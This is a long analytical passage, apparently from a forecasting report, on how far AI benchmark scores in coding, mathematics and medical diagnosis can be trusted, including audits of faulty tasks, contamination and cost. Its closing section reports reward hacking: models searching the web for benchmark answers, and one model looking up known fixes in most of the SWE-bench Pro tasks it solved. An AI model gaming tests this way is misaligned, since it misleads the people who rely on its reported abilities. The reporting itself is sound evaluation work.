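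Those differences are large compared with the four points between first and third place on the general index. A forecaster who used Astra's 166 for both fields would have put it four points too low in mathematics and two points too high in software. Epoch AI had already found in May that most generations of Claude scored above their general scores in software and below them in mathematics. Claude's gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

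OpenAI's own table reverses the order, with Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on every coding test for which it lists both, by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 6.7 on DeepSWE, another software benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, also ranks Astra first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI chose which tests to list and gave Astra some extra instructions on FrontierCode, such as avoiding unrelated changes. But the order also depends on the kind of programming. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, within half a point of Astra, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9%.

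The newest results suggest that the split has persisted in another generation of models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field if they are evenly spread, so the result for any one field is imprecise.

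The top scores in mathematics and software may come from different companies, so a delay at one company would slow the rise of one score without affecting the other. A forecast based on the leader in one field can therefore miss what is happening in the other.

### Size, language and clarity

FrontierCode offers a rare comparison of the same models on smaller and larger jobs. In October 2026 Cognition released a version whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on both versions, and all six scored lower on the new one.

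| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from under eight points on version 1.1 to almost 22 on version 2.0, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Cognition also added new kinds of tasks and made the grading stricter, so size isn't the only reason for these changes. Still, nobody could have predicted from the old scores which models would lose 10 points and which would lose 26.

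The gap between short and long tasks was even wider at the start of the year. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), from February, has 20 long programming tasks, and the best systems passed fewer than one in five. At that time the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%.

The programming language also matters. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python, one of the most common languages in public code. MirrorCode's leaderboard pairs a mainstream language, usually Go, with Ada, for which models have far fewer examples to learn from. A company with old code in a rare language would learn more from MirrorCode's Ada results than from any result in Python.

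Clarity may be the hardest of the three to allow for. In MirrorCode, the model can settle almost any question about what the program should do by running the original, and it can check its progress against the visible tests. Adamczewski thinks this precision is a large part of why models can keep working productively for so long. He describes the benchmark as a way to find out whether AI can do anything in software engineering if people say exactly what they want. Cognition, which has a commercial interest but also sees a lot of everyday programming, reports that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unwritten constraints. Both can be right, because a model might rebuild a 100,000-line program from its documentation and still misread a short request from a colleague.

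A useful forecast specifies the task. For example, someone could check the prediction that a model will rebuild Pkl in Go by the end of 2027, passing every test and using at most 10 billion tokens. The prediction that "AI will reach 90% in programming" is too vague to check, because in June 2026 models had already reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified but not on SWE-bench Pro.

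## The record in medical diagnosis, from exam questions to patients

Proof checkers and test suites give the same result whoever runs them. In medicine, doctors supply the reference answers, write the grading rules and set the human score that companies compare their models with. All three vary between benchmarks. Scores have still risen quickly, and models now beat doctors on many written tests, but studies with people have had much more mixed results.

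### Exam questions

MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, came out in 2020. The best model in the original paper got 37% of the English questions right, below the pass mark of about 60%. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 68% in December 2022, and its Med-PaLM 2 scored 87% in May 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% in late 2024, which left almost no room for later models to score higher.

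Researchers have since altered exam questions to test how much these scores depend on familiar patterns. Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University took 68 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer questions right, a drop of 9 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B got 26 fewer right, a drop of 38 points. The new version is probably harder for people too, because they have to rule out every other option instead of recognizing the right one. But both models had comfortably passed the original questions, and those scores were little help in predicting how differently the change would affect them.

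In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-5 on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) with and without the pictures. Removing the pictures lowered its score from 81% to 68%, a small drop for a test meant to measure how well a model reads medical images. Without the pictures, it also got more than a third right on a subset of questions that needed them, where guessing would give 20%. Some of its score must therefore come from clues in the text, from the answer options or from memory.

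*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) varied the patient but kept the symptoms the same. The researchers described headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea to three cheaper models, the kind that companies are likely to build into symptom checkers, and collected 630 answers. The suggested diagnosis and its urgency changed with the patient's gender. An ordinary exam score can't reveal this, because each exam question describes only one patient. The experiment used only one set of symptoms, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

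### Hard cases from a medical journal

NEJM regularly publishes a difficult case in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis that the hospital has already confirmed. McDuff and colleagues used 302 of these cases to compare 20 internists with a version of Google's PaLM 2 adapted for medicine. The doctors and the model could each list up to ten diagnoses. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 59% of cases and the doctors' lists in 44%, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine* that tabulates such studies. In September 2025, Buckley and colleagues reported 84% for OpenAI's o3 on 377 recent cases from the same series.

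Real diagnosis rarely starts with a complete case history. In SDBench, the stepwise benchmark that Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built from the same series, a language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request. The request must be specific, asking for a complete blood count rather than "blood work", for example. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, and people could tell they were on the wrong track. Each round of questions costs a notional $300, and each test has a price based on a US health system's list.

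For the benchmark, Microsoft also built a scaffold called MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. They rank the most likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the costs and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the scaffold, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, spent $3,431 on a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the scaffold, it asked the patient about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795.

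On the full benchmark, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3 scored 78.6%, both without the scaffold. The scaffold raised o3's score to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain, and cut the cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735. A version that combined several panels' answers reached a record 85.5%. So about 29 of the 36 points between GPT-4o's score and the record came from a better model, and seven from the scaffold.

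o3 did well on SDBench, but when Buckley and colleagues gave it written cases all at once, it put the right diagnosis first in only 60% of them. This is probably because their write-ups stop before the test that settles the diagnosis, while on SDBench a model can order that test and read the result. The cases and grading rules also differ, but the comparison suggests that a more realistic format is not necessarily harder.

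Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, in which MAI-DxO scored 83%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the gains came largely from stronger underlying models and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Yet the headline score was 2.5 points lower than in 2025. This may be because the earlier record came from the more expensive combined version. Microsoft may also have changed other parts of the set-up, or the scores may be close to the benchmark's ceiling. A forecaster can't tell from these two scores alone whether progress has plateaued or the method has changed.

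The scaffold can still matter in individual cases. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient from the *Science* paper who had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems and gave a vague final explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

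### Consultations and written advice

Google's AMIE research tests conversation as well as diagnosis. Actors play patients and type their answers to either a doctor or the AI. In a study by Tu and colleagues with 159 scenarios and 20 primary care doctors, AMIE's first choice was right in 78% of cases and the doctors' in 66%. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three choices in 90% of cases and among the doctors' in 76%. Saab and colleagues later used a newer model and added skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents. In that study, the top three choices included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases for AMIE and 68% for the 19 doctors.

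A chart of AMIE's top-three accuracy would therefore show a ten-point fall. The doctors' score also fell, by eight points, so the new cases were probably harder. AMIE's lead over the doctors is a better basis for comparison, and it barely changed, from 14 points to 12. But doctors don't normally examine patients by text chat, and the lead might be smaller in a format they are used to.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, covers health advice more broadly. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. A reply gains points for including what it should, such as advice to seek emergency care, and loses points for harmful or wrong statements. GPT-4.1 marks the replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its marks agree with doctors' about as often as doctors agree with one another.

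OpenAI reports separate scores for each model on the full benchmark, the hardest conversations, and criteria that at least two doctors had validated.

| | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 32.0% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Hard conversations | 0.0% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
| Validated criteria | 88.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% |

From o3 to GPT-5, the score rose by 7 points on the full benchmark, 15 on the hard conversations and 3 on the validated criteria. Extrapolating from the hard conversations would lead a forecaster to expect rapid progress, while using the validated criteria would lead them to expect little further improvement. Most of the remaining points depend on criteria that no second doctor has confirmed, and it is unclear how many of these criteria other doctors would accept.

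In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks taken from doctors' conversations with chatbots. About a third come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and difficult conversations are 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. Answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

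The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* also lists scores for the models without that product. GPT-5 scored 46.2, GPT-5.2 scored 45.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. These three models, released over seven months, differed by about two points, while the product's scaffold added eleven. On SDBench, most of the improvement had come from the model. A forecaster who assumes that the model or the scaffold always contributes the same amount would be wrong on one of these tests.

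By July, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* listed a score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is adjusted for answer length, presumably because longer answers can meet more criteria, so it may not be comparable with all the April scores.

Other new benchmarks measure more than diagnosis. NOHARM uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. The worst of 31 models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in 22% of cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing tests of medical knowledge. Higher knowledge scores are therefore a weak basis for predicting fewer dangerous mistakes. PhysicianBench tasks require models to work in patient records and take an average of 27 actions each. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) also covers more than diagnostic accuracy, and *DiagTrace*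 (November 2026) is another interactive test of clinical decisions. All of these benchmarks are too new to show a trend.

### When doctors disagree about the answer

Every diagnostic benchmark scores answers against a reference diagnosis, which can be wrong. Errors are less likely in NEJM's published cases because these usually end with a decisive test. Benchmarks built from ordinary hospital records rely on what the hospital's doctors concluded. If the doctors were wrong in one case out of 20, a perfect diagnostician would score 95%, and a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes could score higher.

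Grading adds a smaller error. Nori and colleagues had doctors regrade 112 diagnoses that SDBench's automatic judge had marked, half made by MAI-DxO and half by people. The doctors disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it had been too strict in four of the five. If that sample is typical, the judge lowers scores by just under three points overall, which is more than the difference between MAI-DxO's results in 2025 and 2026.

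Doctors disagree more when they have to say what a new finding means. SCT-Bench has 750 questions about how new information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment, and it scores each answer against the range of answers from a panel of experts. The usual method gives full credit for the panel's most common answer and partial credit for the others. Suppose six of ten experts say that a test result makes a disease more likely, three say it makes no difference and one says it makes the disease less likely. These answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points, so the experts average 77%. A model that always picked the most common answer would score 100%, but it would be misleading to call it 23 points better at medicine than the experts.

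Some test designers avoid the problem by choosing clear cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial of medical chatbots, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors revise ten scenarios until all three agreed on what the patient should do. This makes the answer key reliable but excludes the ambiguous cases that make diagnosis difficult, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle them.

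SDBench's published NEJM cases are also unusual in that all of the patients are ill, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system suspects a serious disease in someone who is healthy. Suppose a family doctor has 1,000 patients, ten of whom are seriously ill, and two systems each detect nine of the ten. If one system raises a false alarm for 1% of the other patients, about half of its warnings are right. If the second does so for 10%, it warns 99 healthy people, and only one in 12 of its warnings is right. The two systems could have the same score on SDBench.

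### How much better than doctors?

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced doctors (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years of experience, but all were generalists, and they weren't allowed to consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft had a good reason to ban these, because the cases and their solutions are online, but doctors don't normally work without them.

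The *Science* version added a group of doctors who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the new results, including those for more typical cases from an emergency department.

| Cases | References allowed for doctors | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, 2025 version | No | 20% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
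| NEJM, 2026 version | No | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| NEJM, 2026 version | Yes | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Emergency department, 2026 | – | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

Access to references cut the ratio from 3.8 to 2.3 without any change in the AI. Search tools had a similar effect in McDuff and colleagues' study, raising the share of cases that doctors diagnosed correctly from about a third unaided to 44%. On typical emergency cases, the ratio was smaller still. MAI-DxO is still well ahead in every row, so the weak comparison group explains only part of its lead. IT之家 points out that hospitals would normally send the NEJM cases to specialists or a team from several departments. The study included neither, so how MAI-DxO would do against specialists is unknown.

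Doctors' scores also depend heavily on the format. Ferber and colleagues had ten doctors work through 311 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a large public set of hospital records, with only eight possible diagnoses across all the cases. The doctors scored 78% and the AI 88%. Doctors scored only 47% on SDBench's emergency cases, which come from a related set of records. A forecast that AI will "match doctors" therefore has to specify the test.

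Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested it at three points between each patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first assessment, when the least information was available, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 67% of patients, compared with 55% for doctors, a difference of nine patients. Its lead was larger on the same paper's written management cases, where it scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. However, o1 saw only text, while doctors in an emergency room can also look at the patient.

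In psychiatry, people still outperform models on some measures. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts in simulated consultations. On five objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees beat the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 points and the experts beat it by 37. The best models, however, were rated higher for expressing empathy and for the rigor of their diagnoses. The results may differ so much from those on NEJM cases because a psychiatric interview depends more on finding out the right information than a written case does.

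Language models can also be compared with traditional diagnostic software. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) cites a benchmarking study from the same year that found language models had not yet matched such software in diagnosing rare diseases. A model can be much more accurate than generalist doctors and still be less accurate than a tool hospitals already have.

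### Doctors working with AI

In most hospitals a doctor would make the final decision, so it is more useful to know how much AI improves the doctor's accuracy than how accurate the AI is alone. Three studies measured the accuracy of doctors alone, doctors using AI, and AI alone. The last column of the table below shows how much of the gap between doctors and AI closed when the doctors used it.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the lead gained |
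|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, NEJM cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The diagnosis trial had 50 doctors and six written cases, and the management trial had 92 doctors and five cases. Both used GPT-4, so a newer model can't explain the difference between 11% and 91%. Doctors may be more willing to accept a suggestion about treatment than to give up their own diagnosis. With so few cases, both percentages are very imprecise. Still, a forecaster who took the first trial as typical would have badly underestimated the benefit in the second.

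Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. In early 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes in the background and interrupted them only when it found a possible problem. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

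The Penda study is the largest of these and took place in normal working conditions, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI helped to run it, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes. Reviewers who judge care from the notes may see fewer errors simply because more is written down. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors would be hard to detect in how they feel about a week later.

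Two newer reports also give reason for caution. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) covers a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but didn't make them more accurate. A hospital might buy the software just to save time, but no diagnostic benchmark would have predicted that benefit. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

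### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean and colleagues studied how people use language models without a doctor involved. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of the ten scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants had to choose among five kinds of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they were considering. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

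When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to a model, it named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models did so in about 69% of cases. Fewer than 34.5% of participants included a relevant condition in their final answer. So the rate fell by about 26 percentage points because the models didn't get the information they needed or didn't use it well, and by at least another 34 because participants didn't adopt a correct suggestion.

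The control group named conditions correctly roughly 47% of the time, compared with about a third for chatbot users, so its odds of success were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right care at most 44% of the time, no better than the control group, while the models alone averaged 56%.

The conversations show how this happened. Sixteen of the 30 that the researchers read closely began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct, so participants had to pick the right one themselves. When two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

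The trial is especially useful to forecasters because it also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted its results. The researchers gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios. A company could therefore improve its chatbot's score with simulated patients without knowing whether it was helping real ones.

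The trial has limits too. The participants weren't ill, and someone who really had severe chest pain might describe it more carefully than they did, or less carefully. All ten conditions were common, so people could often find them with an ordinary search. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, before reasoning models were in general use.

### Would newer models close the gap?

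There is reason to think newer models would do better in the chatbot trial, which used models from an older generation. The Decoder reports that doctors could improve the HealthBench answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors without that help. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this would necessarily help users.

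A better interface might matter more. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms are important, so they ask. A chatbot that took a proper history could recover much of the 26 points that the models lost through incomplete or misunderstood descriptions, and AMIE's results with actors suggest that a system designed to take histories can do it well. A chatbot that gave one clear recommendation, instead of two or three possibilities, might recover some of the other 34 points. The Penda tool, which interrupted clinicians only when something looked wrong, suggests that design matters for professionals as well.

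Other results from 2026 suggest that models still have trouble with conversations in which the facts arrive gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026) found that models deciding how urgently patients need care tend to stick with the first complaint and don't properly account for what they learn later. According to M3 Global Research, Rao and colleagues similarly found in *JAMA Network Open* that models settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible. MAI-DxO's panel includes a member meant to prevent this mistake, so a scaffold may help, but someone using an ordinary chatbot doesn't have that scaffold.

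Newer models would probably do better in a repeat of the chatbot trial, because they make fewer medical mistakes and ask more questions. It is much less certain that their users would beat people with a search engine. With the old models, users' success rate was about 13 points lower than the control group's. The control group may also do better now, because search engines give AI-written answers.

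### Using a diagnostic score in a forecast

A rising diagnostic score is good evidence that later models will do better on similar written cases. It is also some evidence that they will give better second opinions, since o1 beat doctors on real emergency records as well as on written cases. The studies support only wide ranges for outcomes that depend on how people use the model. If the next model is ten points more accurate than the current one, and doctors gain the same share as in the three studies with doctors, their own accuracy will rise by between one and nine points. It is uncertain whether members of the public would become more or less accurate.

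Predicting patients' health from benchmark scores involves still more steps. A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time, changes the treatment and concerns an illness that treatment can improve. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda came with no clear change in how patients felt. To predict fewer deaths or faster recoveries from a higher SDBench score, a forecaster would need evidence for each of these steps, and so far there is very little.

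Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that will be a good test of such forecasts. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. AI led doctors by 47 points on NEJM cases when the doctors had references, by 33 points on simulated emergency cases, and by 12 points on real emergency records, though the last result came from a much older model. These figures suggest a lead well below 47 points in the new study, and perhaps below 33. Microsoft has not given a start date.

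## Checking whether a score is sound

A forecaster who has collected a record like those above should check each score before fitting a line. It makes sense to check the tasks first, because a faulty task affects every model, and sampling error last, because its formula is valid only if nothing else is wrong with the score.

### Faulty tasks: the FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath shows how many errors expert authors and reviewers can miss. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), early human reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the set again using AI. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A thorough human review was to follow. A month later, the final figure was 42%. Of the 147 faulty problems, 128 were in Tiers 1 to 3, where Epoch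 AI corrected all but five.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. For example, one of the public problems was worded incorrectly until Epoch AI fixed it in January. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as worded but didn't match the answer key.

All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their rankings stayed similar because the same faults had lowered every model's score. For its capability index, Epoch AI divides old scores by the share of problems that were sound, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. That share was 57% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 60% for Tier 4, so an old Tier 4 score of 30% becomes 50%.

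This adjustment is only approximate. Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, but dividing the old score by 0.6 gives only 59%. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 problems. If the model had kept all 17 and solved the 12 problems that Epoch AI corrected in that tier, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. So the corrected problems were probably easier for it than the rest, though the two runs may have differed in other ways too. The 52% estimated earlier for GPT-5.2 Pro may therefore be too low.

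### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slow progress reflected limits in the models or flaws in the tasks, it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

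They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the code, such as using a function name that the description didn't give. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a repair to a mathematics library that fixed three separate problems, but the description covered only one of them, while the tests covered all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

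Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set of 500, so a model that failed them all could score at most 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that limit, which explains much of the slowdown. But Claude Mythos 5 then scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. We can't tell from the score alone whether it remembered the expected code, whether it guessed what the tests required, or whether OpenAI was too quick to call some tasks nearly impossible.

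OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these tasks and found 200 broken. Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

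If every broken task rejected good code, no honest solver could score much above 70%, yet Mythos 5 had reached 80.3%. Part of the reason is that some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers thought was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Because lenient tests raise scores while strict ones lower them, dividing a score by the share of sound tasks doesn't correct it here. The audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed most lenient tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

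### Contamination and what private tests prevent

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For every task, GPT-5 received the description, the correct fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details that could only have come from its training. A judge model rated how much of this information the other model produced. A second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

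All three models had memorized at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a task from little more than its ID. This proves exposure but doesn't show how many points it added. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. Memory may also have helped on sound tasks, where it is hard to tell from skill. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may use something it has memorized without being able to recite it.

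Private questions stay out of training data collected from the web, but a company with legitimate access can still train on them. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath under a verbal agreement not to train on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know an AI company was paying, and that Epoch AI didn't explain the access agreement when it first announced the partnership. Anyone who saw OpenAI's 25% score for o3 at the time therefore lacked a fact they needed to judge it. Holding back some problems even from the sponsor, as Epoch AI did, gives outsiders a way to check such scores.

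Private questions can also leak during testing, because the evaluator has to send them to whoever runs the model. For data security, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks. The connection failed so often that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. Keeping problems private also makes errors harder to find. Only Epoch AI and a few others could have noticed the errors in FrontierMath's private problems, whereas anyone can inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

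### Different conditions, different scores

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark if evaluators run the test differently. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in its own test in April 2025. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more inference effort or a different set of questions. Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings".

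The choice of questions probably can't explain the gap by itself. OpenAI's 25% of 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, while Epoch AI's 10% of 290 is about 29. If the larger set contained nearly all of the 180, o3 solved fewer problems even though it was given more. The model had also changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it later released was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December. The 10% is therefore the better figure for forecasting what customers can use.

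Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Using the same scaffold for every model makes comparisons fairer, but it may not show what the best model can do in its developer's own product. Forecasters can use either kind of score, as long as they don't mix the two in one trend line.

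Missing answers are easy to overlook. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems. A score of 70% on those 477 tasks would become between 67% and 71% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 the model solved. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had connection errors on eight of 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 officially solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight, which is unlikely, it would have scored 19%.

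### Paying more for each question

ARC Prize, which runs the abstract-puzzle test ARC-AGI, measured how much extra computing during inference can raise a score. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. That is about seven and a half doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.6 points on average.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much of the long-run rise goes with higher spending. They combined scores from Epoch AI with the prices that companies charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They first fitted a trend in time alone, then added the cost of running the test:

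logit(score) = a + b × years

logit(score) = a + b × years + c × log(cost)

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which accounts for the 100% limit on scores. If *b* is much smaller in the second equation, much of the apparent progress came with higher spending. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, *b* was 1.30 in the first equation and 0.68 in the second among the models that offered the best score for their price. Starting from 50%, the first value leads to 79% after a year and the second to 66%. If the budget per question had stayed the same, the gain would therefore have been 16 points instead of 29.

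Spending mattered less in the other two fields that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Record scores rose 12% faster than cost-adjusted ones on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on a mock version of the AIME. They suggest that new training methods improved models on these tests without directly making them more expensive to run. But the SWE-bench estimate comes from only 13 models and is very uncertain. Even the GPQA result depends on which models they include. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set a record, perhaps because seven are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of spending.

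A gain from extra spending is still real for anyone willing to pay, but extending the trend assumes that spending will keep rising too. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, even though the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10. At those rates, a question that costs $1 today would cost between $9 and $324 in two years. A forecaster should record the cost of each score, or at least the effort setting, and state the budget the forecast assumes.

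### Models that exploit the scoring

Models can also pass a test without doing the work it is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Unlike contamination, this happens during the test. Benchmarks made from old software bugs are especially vulnerable, because the correct repair is usually online. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

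Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model had looked up the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. After Cursor removed the later history of each project and blocked nearly all internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

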